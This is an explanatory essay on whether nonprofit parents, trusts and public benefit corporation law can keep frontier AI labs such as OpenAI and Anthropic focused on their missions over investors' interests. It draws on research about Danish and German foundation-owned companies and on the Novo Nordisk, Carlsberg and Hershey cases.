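# Can a nonprofit parent keep a frontier AI lab's mission above its investors' interests?

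## What it means for a nonprofit to control a company

A nonprofit, which has no owners, controls a company when it has the power to choose the company's directors. The company can otherwise be an ordinary business that sells beer, medicine or software, pays its managers well, and has outside investors who expect a return. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, lists Carlsberg, the Guardian newspaper, Rolex, Hershey and IKEA among the businesses that foundations or charitable trusts own or control. Such companies are common in Northern Europe, especially Denmark, and rare in the United States and Britain. In artificial intelligence, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a nonprofit parent, and its competitor Anthropic gives a trust the power to elect most of its directors.

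People who set up these structures at AI companies hope that a stated purpose will take priority over investors' interests when the two conflict. Whether it does depends partly on the law, so a few legal ideas need explaining first.

### Nonprofits, missions and duties

A nonprofit is an organization that may not distribute its surpluses to owners or insiders. A nonprofit hospital, for example, can make a great deal of money, but it must keep that money or spend it on its purpose. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann built the leading economic theory of nonprofits around this ban in a 1980 article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) applies the same idea to foundations that own businesses. These foundations have no owners or members, so some writers call them "self-owning institutions". The ban is also part of American tax law, where no part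 of a charity's net earnings may go to a private person with an interest in its activities, according to the IRS page *Inurement/private benefit*.

Hansmann argued that people want such organizations because of what economists call contract failure. A patient in an emergency cannot compare hospitals or judge the treatment, so a hospital with owners could cut corners and pass the savings to them. The ban on distributing profits removes much of the reward for doing so. The Columbia essay objects that nonprofits also control breweries and candy makers, whose customers can judge the product. It argues instead that a purpose that visibly reduces profit motivates managers and staff, and that having no shareholders removes a party with the power to redirect the organization. Both explanations depend on there being no owners who take profits. Once a nonprofit sells shares in a company it controls,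 that company has such owners, and the ban no longer covers everyone with money at stake.

A nonprofit's mission is the purpose written into its charter. Directors of an ordinary corporation owe fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty, to its shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe these duties to its charitable purposes, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains. Typically only fellow directors and the attorney general, the state official who supervises charities, can sue over a breach.

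A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with shareholders that falls between a nonprofit and an ordinary corporation. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the state code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get. An informed and disinterested director satisfies the duty unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders, not members of the public harmed by the company, can sue to enforce this duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

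### Profits in one set of hands, votes in another

At a hypothetical company, Larkfield Instruments, a foundation is entitled to 25% of the profits and appoints every board member, while investors are entitled to the other 75% and appoint none. Rights to a share of profits or sale value are called cash-flow rights. The power to appoint and remove directors, or to veto major decisions, is a control right. People tend to think of the two as one thing, ownership, because in a simple company the same people hold both.

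Share classes can separate voting control from economic ownership. In *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a review of the international evidence, Thomsen (2018) writes that Danish foundations traditionally kept A shares, which carry many votes, and sold B shares, which carry few. Thomsen adds that institutional investors have in recent decades refused to buy into new dual-class issues. A charter can also create a special class of stock whose main function is to appoint the board.

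Suppose Larkfield earns $400 million in a year, of which $100 million goes to the foundation and $300 million to the investors. It could earn another $80 million by launching a product early, but the board thinks the product is unsafe and waits. The delay costs the foundation $20 million and the investors $60 million, though the investors had no vote on it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, find this conflict at both OpenAI and Anthropic, where profit-seeking investors supply the money and self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice.

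The foundation also has a financial interest. It has lost $20 million that it could have spent on good works, so one of its directors could sincerely argue for the early launch on charitable grounds. Thomsen points out that foundation boards generally prefer to own a successful business because it gives them more money to donate and more prestige.

The investors also have bargaining power. If Larkfield needs $2 billion for a factory next year, they can refuse to provide it or ask for board seats in return. If they buy new shares on the old terms, the foundation's share of the profits might fall from 25% to 20%, but it would still appoint every director. These invented numbers are close to OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake at 26% when the company reorganized in October 2025, and the Foundation appoints the whole board.

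### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who appoints the company's directors | Controller's claim on profits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation that owns a company | The foundation, through its votes | Dividends on its shares | Carlsberg |
| Charity with a for-profit subsidiary | The charity | Varies, and can be a minority stake | OpenAI |
| Trust that elects directors | The trust, for some or most seats | None | Anthropic |
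| Public benefit corporation with no outside controller | The shareholders | No separate controller | MPower Financing |

A foundation-owned company usually starts with an entrepreneur who wants to secure the firm's future and gives its shares to a foundation. The gift is irrevocable. Thomsen writes that most such foundations aim both to preserve and develop the company and to fund philanthropy from its dividends. This matters for any comparison with AI because profit can serve both goals. If a charter requires a foundation to keep a brewery healthy and fund science from the proceeds, higher profits help it do both, so serious conflicts between profit and mission should be uncommon.

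Sometimes the charity comes first and creates a for-profit subsidiary to further its mission, often to raise capital that donors will not give. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added its for-profit arm in 2019. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) notes that the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity despite its name, so the 5% annual payout rule for most large American foundations does not apply to it. The Columbia essay groups this type with Carlsberg's under the label "enterprise foundations", which is fair as a description of their legal structure. But unlike Carlsberg's, OpenAI's mission concerns the safety and effects of what the company sells, so the mission and the business can conflict in everyday decisions.

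A trust can hold votes without any claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company designed its trust to insulate the trustees from financial interest in Anthropic. The Harvard chapter describes the legal form as a purpose trust. A purpose trust serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries who could take a bad trustee to court, as those of an ordinary trust can, so its founder must name someone else to enforce the terms. Trustees with no financial stake lose no money when the company forgoes revenue. But the chapter also cites research in which foundation-owned firms did best when the foundation's directors thought of themselves as "virtual owners", and it is harder for trustees to think that way when they receive no dividends.

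OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), each with a controller added. In a PBC without one, the mission depends on which directors the shareholders choose and what those directors decide to do. The first Delaware ruling on PBC directors' duties, which came only on July 29, 2026, suggests how loosely the form binds them. MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for university, approved a deal that would raise two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%, as Wachtell Lipton (2026) recount. Other stockholders sued, mainly because a committee of directors had not pursued alternatives that might have paid them more. The court dismissed the claims. Directors selling control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the best value for stockholders, but the court held that PBC directors must balance that value against the interests of people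 the company affects and its stated public benefit. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect boards to enjoy "significant protection and flexibility" as a result. A board can use that flexibility to protect the mission or to favor the investors taking control.

### The claim in five premises

The claim that a nonprofit parent can keep a company's mission above its investors' interests breaks into five parts:

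1. The nonprofit has legal power over the company.
2. That power lasts.
3. The people who hold it put the mission first.
4. They can use it against investors, staff and the need for revenue.
5. Someone can enforce the mission if they do not.

The first four conditions must all hold at the same time. Enforcement is a backstop, since a board that is committed to the mission and has real power doesn't need anyone to sue it, but it is risky to assume the nonprofit will always have such a board.

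A nonprofit parent's legal power over a company can be partial or temporary. A parent that alone appoints and removes directors has more power than one that shares the power of removal. The OpenAI Foundation shares it with the company's shareholders, who can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of that restructuring. OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) preserves the nonprofit's control only "so long as" it holds a particular class of stock. A Danish foundation cannot dissolve itself or return its endowment to the founders, but it may lose control of the company if it sells shares or lets new investors dilute its votes.

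The law offers little help with motives. Gadinis (2026), in lecture slides on corporate law and AI, concludes that each of these legal forms gives discretion to people committed to the mission, but none dictates how they use it. Much therefore depends on who those people are and what else they do. Hansmann and Thomsen use the term "managerial distance" for the degree to which separate people and bodies run the foundation and the company. At zero distance, the same people sit on both boards, so they would have to dismiss themselves to dismiss the company's directors. Greater distance also has a drawback, because outsiders know less about the business.

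Committed people with full legal power may still find that using it would do too much damage. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed social commitments. They attribute this to possible takeovers and to boards' mistaken belief that they must maximize shareholder value, and their remedies move power away from shareholders. The Harvard chapter argues that AI companies did this but remained exposed to pressure from scarce engineers and suppliers of computing power. These groups also hold equity, but they don't need a vote because they can leave or withhold what the company cannot replace. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to quit en masse and the company rehired him within days. A parent could remove every investor and still face some of this pressure,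 just as a nonprofit hospital still has to meet its payroll.

Enforcement is difficult because those entitled to sue may not want to. The Harvard chapter makes this point about Anthropic's trust, whose terms let the company and certain stockholders sue. They might well sue trustees who harm the business, but presumably not lax trustees who permit something unsafe and profitable. Attorneys general have no such financial interest, but they have many other charities to watch.

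### What counts as keeping a mission

Three tests are better than profitability for judging whether a nonprofit parent keeps a company's mission above its investors' interests: whether the nonprofit keeps control, whether the mission's wording stays the same, and whether the company makes decisions that cost investors money for the mission's sake. Most research on foundation-owned companies has used profitability. Earning as much as rivals shows that the model is financially viable, but not whether the company gave anything up for its purpose.

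Anyone with the charter and the share register can check who controls a company. The wording of its mission is nearly as easy to check, but easier to overrate. "Benefits all of humanity", the core of OpenAI's mission, rules out very little by itself. The same wording also creates different duties in different charters, since a nonprofit's directors must pursue the mission while a public benefit corporation's directors must balance it against the stockholders' interests. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists a condition that the new company's mission be identical to the nonprofit's, and a separate condition that the company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Delaware's attorney general evidently saw the difference in duties, since the second condition would have been unnecessary if identical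 wording created an identical duty.

Costly decisions matter most, because a foundation could keep all its votes and every word of its stated mission yet never act differently from an ordinary owner. They are also the hardest to see. In the case of Larkfield's delayed product, an outsider sees only a launch that happens a year later than it might have. The company's accounts don't record the $80 million it did not earn. The board's reasons are private and probably mixed, since an unsafe product also brings lawsuits. A firm whose product is merely late also has every reason to call the delay a matter of principle.

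Successful control may leave even less evidence, because managers who know that the foundation would refuse a plan will not propose it. There would then be no refusals to count, as at a company whose foundation never objects to anything. Even when a safety body does intervene, the number of interventions is hard to interpret. Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, told a court that the committee had formally requested the delay of a model twice and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but could not establish when or why the committee acted, and asked OpenAI to publish both. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays did it little harm. To distinguish between these explanations, an outsider would also need to know how much each delay harmed the company and what the company would have done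 without the request.

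## Does foundation control last? The statistical record

Denmark offers the best evidence on whether a nonprofit's control of a company lasts, because foundations own a larger share of the economy there than in any other country. In *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*, a research review for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary, Thomsen (2026) counts more than 1,300 Danish foundations registered as this type, but only perhaps 400 to 500 of them own companies, and about 100 large ones account for over 95% of the economic activity. Foundation-owned companies employ more than 6% of Danish workers, do more than 30% of business research and development, and make up over half the value of the Danish stock market.

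### Why Danish foundations keep control

The founder's gift of shares is irrevocable, so the heirs cannot sell them. In an ordinary family company, the next generation inherits the shares, and some heirs may want to sell them for cash.

The gift alone would not stop the foundation itself from selling, but the charter makes that difficult. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) explains that the charter typically makes owning the company the foundation's most important objective. A board that sold would therefore be giving up part of the purpose it has a legal duty to pursue, whereas an ordinary charity can treat its shares as an investment and sell when the price is good.

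Shares with extra votes also help foundations keep control. According to Thomsen's 2018 review, Sweden's Wallenberg foundations hold more than half the votes in the investment company Investor with 23% of its capital. Institutional investors now refuse to buy new issues of low-vote shares. If a foundation's company issues ordinary shares instead, the foundation must buy its portion or its percentage of the votes will fall.

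Denmark also has a regulator, the Foundation Authority, which must approve any change to a foundation's charter and any extraordinary decision that might leave the foundation unable to fulfil its purpose. The Authority can demand information, send in an outside auditor or lawyer, and replace the board, though it rarely goes that far. But Thomsen notes that it checks only whether foundations obey the law and their charters, and cannot intervene in business decisions. A board that kept an inconvenient purpose in its charter but neglected it in the company's daily business might therefore never hear from the regulator.

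### Ten years of Danish companies

Thomsen and colleagues followed 394 non-financial companies that Danish foundations controlled in 2003, tracking them until 2012, and compared them with about 50,000 other limited companies. Most of the other companies were small, with an average of 38 employees against 817 at the foundation-owned companies, so the researchers also compared the foundation-owned companies separately with large companies and with family firms, defined as those in which a family held at least 5%.

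The table shows how foundation-owned companies differed from each group after adjustment for size, industry and profitability.

| Measure | Against all other companies | Against large companies | Against family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the main owner's stake | 3.5 points lower | 2.7 points lower | 2.6 points lower |
| Odds of closing or merging into another company | 36% lower | 58% lower | No clear difference |
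| Top managers leaving per year | 0.07 fewer | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer |
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |

The first row is the most direct evidence on durable control. It reports the standard deviation of the largest owner's stake over the decade. A stake that stayed at 60% for five years and at 40% for the next five would have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The average was 11.6 points for foundation-owned companies and 15 for the others, so foundations' stakes did vary, but less than other owners' stakes. The measure is also a poor guide to votes, because a foundation with high-vote shares can sell much of its stake and still appoint the board. Thomsen and colleagues caution that a varying stake need not mean unstable control.

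Family firms are the harder comparison because they too have a committed owner. Foundations' stakes were steadier than families', but foundation-owned companies were not clearly less likely to close or merge. Much of the stability may therefore come from having a committed owner, whether a foundation or a family. Ten years is also too short to show how family firms fare over several generations, when a foundation's permanence should matter most.

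Manager turnover suggests that foundations are not passive owners, at least where money is concerned. In normal years, their companies lost fewer managers than other companies of the same size. After an unprofitable year, that difference disappeared, and they lost more managers than family firms did. Thomsen and colleagues suggest this is because owner-managers find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives, but they could not tell which managers left voluntarily.

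Low debt helps foundation control last because lenders may take over a company that cannot pay them. On average, equity (the owners' own money) financed 52% of assets at foundation-owned companies, compared with 42% at other companies.

Thomsen and colleagues estimate that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of others. Some of this gap arises because founders might typically give their companies to a foundation some 30 years after starting them, so a company that failed after 10 years never had the chance to become foundation-owned. To exclude these early failures, the researchers also looked only at companies that had reached the age of 30. By age 60, about 80% of the ordinary companies had gone, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. The survival curves do not adjust for size, however, and larger companies tend to last longer.

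A company can also survive after its foundation loses control. A direct test of whether control lasts would be to take every foundation that received a controlling stake in, for example, 1950, and count how many still had it today. The Danish study started with foundations that were in control in 2003. The official register it used lists only foundations with a controlling influence, so a foundation that had sold its company in the 1990s would not appear. Such a sample would miss a case like Britain's Wellcome Trust, which once owned a drug company and is now purely a charity. The Danish figures are good evidence that established control is stable from one year to the next, but they probably overstate how often a new foundation will keep control for generations.

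### Profits and growth

A foundation that ran its company badly would eventually have little left to control. The studies in Thomsen's 2018 review mostly contradict the prediction of standard economic theory that foundations will run their companies badly. The theory predicts this because a foundation's directors take no share of the profits and no hostile bidder can threaten to replace them. Among the largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992, foundation-owned ones earned about the same returns as the rest. Listed foundation-owned companies also matched their peers in the late 1990s, on both profits and stock-market returns.

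A later study by Børsting and colleagues, which Thomsen also describes, covered all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, including many small ones. On average they earned a lower return on assets than other companies, but the large ones did better than other companies of their size, while the small ones did worse. Since the large companies do most of the business, an average weighted by size favors foundation ownership. Thomsen's explanation is that any large company has to delegate decisions to professional managers, so having an owner with a personal profit motive matters less. Large companies can also finance more of their own investment.

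Foundation-owned companies in the same study grew more slowly than others, by 4.8% a year compared with 6.7%. Over twelve years, those rates compound to total growth of about 76% and 118%. Foundations tend to avoid large acquisitions, heavy borrowing and new share issues, partly because new shares can dilute their votes. This caution protects their control but also limits how fast their companies can expand.

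German results are slightly less favorable. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, compared 164 foundation-owned companies with 757 others of similar size in the same industries from 2003 to 2012. The median return on assets was 6.7% for the foundation-owned companies and 7.5% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Returns at the foundation-owned companies also varied less, and the return per unit of risk was about the same. As in Denmark, foundation ownership looked best among the largest companies. Draheim and Franke suspect that the boards of small foundations often consist of local dignitaries with little pay and no business background. They also cite interviews in which 95% of managers at foundation-owned companies called difficulty raising new equity a problem, although only 24% considered it a strong disadvantage. A foundation could qualify for the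 study with as little as 2% of the votes or equity, and in about a third of the sample it did not have a majority of the votes, so those companies are weaker evidence about control.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), the newest international study, is more positive. It covered 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020 and compared the 97 owned by foundations with similar companies owned by families or investors. The foundation-owned companies' return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher, and investors valued them more highly relative to their assets. Several company-owning foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research, though that does not make the results wrong. Much of this small literature comes from a few researchers, and Thomsen himself advises readers to treat it with some skepticism.

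Researchers disagree about how outside shareholders affect foundation-owned companies. Schröder and Thomsen found that unlisted ones were more profitable and invested more than listed ones, possibly because no outside investors were pressing for short-term earnings. Block, Jarchow and colleagues, in *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany*, found no significant difference. In an earlier study of Denmark and Sweden by Hansmann and Thomsen, listed foundation-owned companies outperformed comparable listed companies, while unlisted ones underperformed. These results do not show whether investors without control gradually pull a foundation's company towards their own interests.

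### Is the foundation the cause?

Founders tend to give foundations their successful companies, because a sound, profitable business is worth preserving and a failing one leaves little to donate. Draheim and Franke call the resulting tilt towards large companies a "birth-bias". Some founders may also have run their companies cautiously, with low debt and loyal staff, before any foundation existed. Thomsen and colleagues accept that long-term thinking could be partly a cause of foundation ownership, rather than only a result of it.

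Researchers usually isolate an owner's effect by studying companies before and after a change of owner, but this is hard to do for foundations because foundation ownership rarely changes. Kuhn and Thomsen did find some companies that had switched to foundation ownership and compared them with similar companies that had not. According to Thomsen's review, performance did not change significantly after the switch. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of averages, and it suggests that switching to foundation ownership has little effect on profits.

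Schröder and Thomsen reply that selection cannot explain everything. The foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and no founder can predict a company's profits that far ahead. Unusually high profits also tend to fade within about five years, so any head start at the time of the gift should have disappeared long ago. The argument has some force, but the sample includes only foundations that still control listed companies. It leaves out those whose companies collapsed or were sold, and including them might have lowered the average results.

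Survival, like profit, is weak evidence of whether a foundation kept a social mission, since a company can last a century just because people like its products. Lower profits are ambiguous too. Block and colleagues found that German companies owned by charitable foundations earned less than those owned by family foundations, whose beneficiaries are the founder's relatives. The charities might have accepted lower profits for the sake of their values, but Block and colleagues suggest that some people who run charitable foundations lack the business knowledge or motivation to supervise a company well.

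*Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), also by Schröder and Thomsen, comes closer to measuring social aims. It compares listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size and industry from 2003 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies had higher environmental and social scores, kept up their environmental and social work during the financial crisis, and committed to larger emission cuts after the Paris climate agreement. In the 2026 review, Thomsen reports a more concrete difference found by Conyon and colleagues. After Denmark reformed parental leave in 2002, the leave employees took rose by 1.3 to 2 weeks more at foundation-owned companies than at comparable family firms.

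These findings suggest that foundation ownership is associated with better treatment of employees and the environment. But they concern general good conduct, not the specific purpose in each foundation's charter. A company could score well on emissions and parental leave while selling a product that its foundation's charter should have led it to withhold.

### Common in Denmark, rare in the United States

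Even if foundation-owned companies do about as well as others, there are few of them, partly because a founder must give away a fortune to create one. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022), in *Enterprise Foundations*, add that high Nordic wealth taxes used to make the gift less costly, since much of the money would otherwise have gone to the state. They also mention trust and the rule of law. A foundation has no outside owners to defend its property, so it depends heavily on honest officials and courts.

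The form became less appealing as those taxes fell. Thomsen writes that far fewer Danish owners now pass their companies to foundations. In *The Rise and Decline of Industrial Foundations as Controlling Owners*, Henrekson, Johansson and Stenkula (2020) trace a similar change in Sweden to tax reforms between 1990 and 2004. They find that controlling owners of listed companies now mostly hold their shares directly, and that the role of foundations is "rapidly declining". This shows that the form's popularity depended on more than how well it protects a company's purpose. It does not by itself show that individual foundations lost control, because foundations' share also shrinks when new companies choose other owners.

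The United States deliberately restricted foundation control of companies. Thomsen writes that foundations with controlling stakes were apparently not unusual there until the Tax Reform Act of 1969. The act limits a private foundation and its insiders, such as major donors, to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock, or up to 35% if an unrelated party controls the company. A foundation above the limit pays a tax of 10% of the value of the excess shares, and a further 200% if it still does not sell them. Thomsen could identify only one American company close to the Danish model, the chocolate maker Hershey.

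Congress worried that foundations would compete unfairly with taxpaying businesses. It also worried that foundation managers would focus on the business and neglect the charity, which is close to the present concern about nonprofits that control AI companies. According to Thomsen's summary, the legal scholar Joel Fleishman considered the limit a mistake because other rules already dealt with unfair subsidies and self-dealing, and a large foundation could afford separate offices for its business and its giving.

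The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 relaxed the 1969 limit, but only if a foundation holds all of a company's voting stock, did not buy that stock, and ensures that the company's profits go to charity. This exception suits a founder who gives away an entire company, but not a business that needs billions from outside shareholders. OpenAI's parent is a public charity, so the 1969 limit does not apply to it.

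## What foundations do with their control

The people who run a foundation can use its votes to pursue the charter's purpose, to make the company more successful, or to benefit themselves. In Denmark, there is little sign that they benefit themselves. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that the average foundation director earns a little over $13,000 a year, about a third of what directors of listed companies earn. One in ten earns nothing, and nobody's pay depends on the company's profits. Directors could still steer the company's contracts to a business they own. Very few such cases have surfaced, perhaps because foundations must disclose these deals in audited accounts, though directors who make them have reason to hide them.

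It is harder to tell whether foundation directors put the foundation's purpose or the company first. Most of them choose their own successors and no outsider can vote them out, so they are free to do either.

### Managerial distance

Hansmann and Thomsen wanted to know why foundation-owned companies do about as well as others even though the directors in control gain nothing from good results. They compared foundation-owned companies with one another and looked for differences in how the foundations were organized. An early version of the study used a sample of 121 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, according to the abstract posted in Langlois (2012), *Virtual Ownership and Managerial Distance*. Later versions covered 113 and then 110 companies, each with a foundation that held more than half the votes.

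*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) measures managerial distance by giving a company one point for each of six signs that its foundation is a separate body.

| Sign of distance | Companies with it |
|---|---|
| No more than two people sit on both boards | 42% |
| Outsiders own some of the company's shares | 42% |
| The company's shares trade on the stock exchange | 13% |
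| The foundation owns more than one company | 27% |
| The foundation and the company have different addresses | 24% |
| The foundation's charter states a general charitable purpose | 73% |

A foundation board with the same members as the company's board has to supervise itself. A share price gives the foundation an outside valuation of the company that its managers do not control, and owning a second company gives it a basis for comparison. Charitable purpose is a less obvious sign, but Hansmann and Thomsen reasoned that directors with good causes to support would want more profit to give away.

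The 2018 version renamed the measure the "Foundation Governance Index" and gave the second point only if the outsiders' shares were unlisted, which made five the highest possible score. The average company scored about two. At 39% of the companies, the two boards overlapped completely.

Companies with more distance were more profitable. Those with at most two shared directors earned 6.4% on their assets, compared with 3.8% for the rest. After adjustment for size, age, industry and year, each extra point on the index was associated with a 1.1 percentage point higher return, a large difference given the average return of 5%. Companies with higher scores also replaced their chief executives more often, especially when profits were poor.

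Returns were highest where one or two members of a typical six-person foundation board also sat on the company's board, and below average where nobody did, so more distance was not always better. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a board with one or two shared members is independent but still well informed. Companies also did worse if their foundation had its own full-time chief executive. The theory doesn't easily explain this, because a separate executive should increase the distance. Hansmann and Thomsen guess that such a person comes to identify with the company and leads the foundation's board to do the same.

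The causation could run the other way, because a profitable company can more easily list its shares and pay for a separate foundation office. To check, Hansmann and Thomsen reconstructed the 1998 index for 84 companies. A high score in 1998 predicted high profits in 2003 to 2008, but high profits in 1998 predicted neither high profits nor a high score later. They acknowledge that a single year's profits are a noisy measure. The association almost vanished when they looked only at changes within each company over time, but few foundations reorganized themselves during those years, so there were few changes to measure. Hansmann and Thomsen conclude that distance probably raises profits, but they think the raw differences are too large for distance alone to explain.

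Denmark's foundation-owned banks, which Hansmann and Thomsen left out of the sample, had the opposite arrangement. A 1988 law let savings associations become companies controlled by foundations, and the rules required more than half of each foundation's board to sit on the bank's board too. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' weak supervision. Parliament dropped the overlap requirement in 2011, after seeing early results from this research. But the banks also differed from the sample in having no admired founder, and many had performed poorly for years before the 1988 law.

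### "Virtual owners" and the missing measure of mission

Hansmann and Thomsen offer two explanations for why distance might help. First, a separate board is harder for the company's managers to win over and less likely to share their blind spots. Second, directors of a separate foundation come to see themselves as "virtual owners" who stand in for the dead founder and feel responsible for what he built. Directors often described their job to the researchers in terms of the founder's wishes. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations, but Hansmann and Thomsen think only the second could explain why foundation-owned companies do well in general.

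Both explanations concern commercial success. The study's outcomes are return on assets, sales growth and the replacement of chief executives, none of which shows whether a company gave anything up to pursue a social purpose. The closest measure is the index's point for charitable purpose, but it only records how broadly the charter words its charitable aims, and it had one of the weakest links to profit.

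The study supports separate boards for a foundation that wants a profitable company. It does not show that separation protects a social mission, and the virtual-owner explanation gives some reason for doubt. A director who sees the company the way its founder would may be reluctant to withhold a product that sells well. Still, a board that wanted to stop an unsafe product would have to resist the managers who proposed it, and separation probably helps it do so. The overlap between OpenAI's two boards, which have largely the same members, is therefore a reason to worry.

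### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

A foundation can control a company with a minority of its capital. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) reports owning more than 25% of the shares in Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. It has about 77% of the votes, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025).

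In 2025 the company was losing the weight-loss market to its rival Eli Lilly, and by November its shares had halved since the start of the year. BNN Bloomberg reported that the foundation pushed for the chief executive's early exit in May. His successor, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and announced 9,000 job cuts in September, with the foundation's support.

The foundation then wanted a much bigger change to the board than the directors did. The directors proposed adding a few people with new skills and keeping most of the existing members. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, said the directors had been too slow to recognize changes in the American market and had let the company expand too much. He told analysts, "It was a matter of speed and scope" (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board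 rift over pace of change*).

The directors called a shareholder meeting to elect new members instead of putting the dispute to a contested vote. Novo Nordisk (2025) explained that they had considered the foundation's majority of the votes. Seven directors, including the chair, Helge Lund, stepped down at the meeting on November 14. Shareholders elected four replacements and made Sørensen chair. Only two of the five shareholder-elected directors were then independent, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*.

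Some investors disliked this. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder with about 1.8%, abstained. The California State Teachers' Retirement System planned to vote against the changes, according to Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025). Neither could affect the result. Sørensen promised at the meeting to look after all shareholders, and the foundation said he would serve for only two or three years.

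Sørensen also remained chair of the foundation, so one person now led both boards. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, the investment company through which the foundation owns its shares, but Novo Holdings replaced him with another member of the foundation's board. The foundation thus reduced its managerial distance just when it most wanted the company to perform better. Hansmann and Thomsen's index would barely change, because it is based on how many people the boards share, not on the jobs those people do.

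The foundation pushed for and decided on the change, which was meant to benefit the company. In March 2026 shareholders added three more directors. By then the company had about 68,800 employees, down from 78,500 the previous November, according to Novo Nordisk (2026). In November 2026 it forecast that adjusted sales and profit for the year would change by no more than 2% in either direction, after earlier warning of a fall of up to 6%. Its shares rose 4.5%, according to Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026). Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum* reports that third-quarter operating profit rose 27% on the company's adjusted measure, but reported profit fell 9% because of write-downs on a drug and on manufacturing.

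It is too early to give the new board much credit for this. A new pill version of Wegovy brought in 5.4 billion kroner in the third quarter. The board may have improved how the company sold the pill, but drugs take years to develop, so the board can't have done much to create it.

The foundation's reasons for intervening matter more to the question of mission than the results do. It wanted faster growth and more attention to the American market. It overruled independent directors and could ignore large investors, which is good evidence that its legal power works in practice. But it used that power to make the company more competitive, which most investors also want, even if some disliked the method. The episode therefore can't show what the foundation would do if its purpose required lower profits.

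### Carlsberg gives up capital and keeps votes

A foundation may also have to choose between owning most of a company and letting it grow. The Carlsberg Foundation funds science and has controlled the brewery since 1882. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its whole board. The foundation's charter used to require it to own a majority of Carlsberg's shares. Whenever the company issued new shares, the foundation had to buy its portion or stop the issue, and it could not afford its portion of a very large issue.

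Carlsberg's managers wanted to make big acquisitions as the world's brewers merged. In 2007 the foundation changed its charter so it could keep a majority of the votes with a much smaller share of the capital. The next year Carlsberg and Heineken bought and split the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle, and Carlsberg sold new shares to help pay for its part. The foundation's stake fell to about 30% of the capital, but it still had well over half the votes.

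The pressure came from the company's plans for growth, and the foundation's board made the decision. Carlsberg became a much larger brewer, but it is less clear whether science gained. The foundation's share of the company shrank, and the deal gave Carlsberg control of Baltika, Russia's largest brewer, which the Russian state seized in 2023. If the foundation had kept its old rule, it would have owned more of a smaller business with less exposure to Russia.

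The change also shows that a foundation can loosen a rule meant to bind it. It did not require Carlsberg to brew or sell anything contrary to the foundation's purpose, and the foundation still appointed the board. But outside shareholders, like Larkfield's investors, would now bear most of the cost if the foundation chose to forgo profit.

### Hershey's trustees try to sell

The trustees who controlled the Hershey chocolate company wanted to give up control. In 1918 Milton Hershey, the founder, had given his shares to a trust that pays for a boarding school for poor children. In 2002 the trust had about 77% of the company's votes and more than half of its money in the company's shares, so the school would suffer if people bought less chocolate. Most of the trustees decided to explore a sale so that they could spread the money across other investments, and the chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered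 about $12.5 billion for the company.

Employees, residents and former pupils protested because they feared a buyer would close local factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a county court to stop the sale. In September the judge temporarily barred the trust from agreeing to a sale. The trustees rejected Wrigley's offer about two weeks later, and many of them soon left the board.

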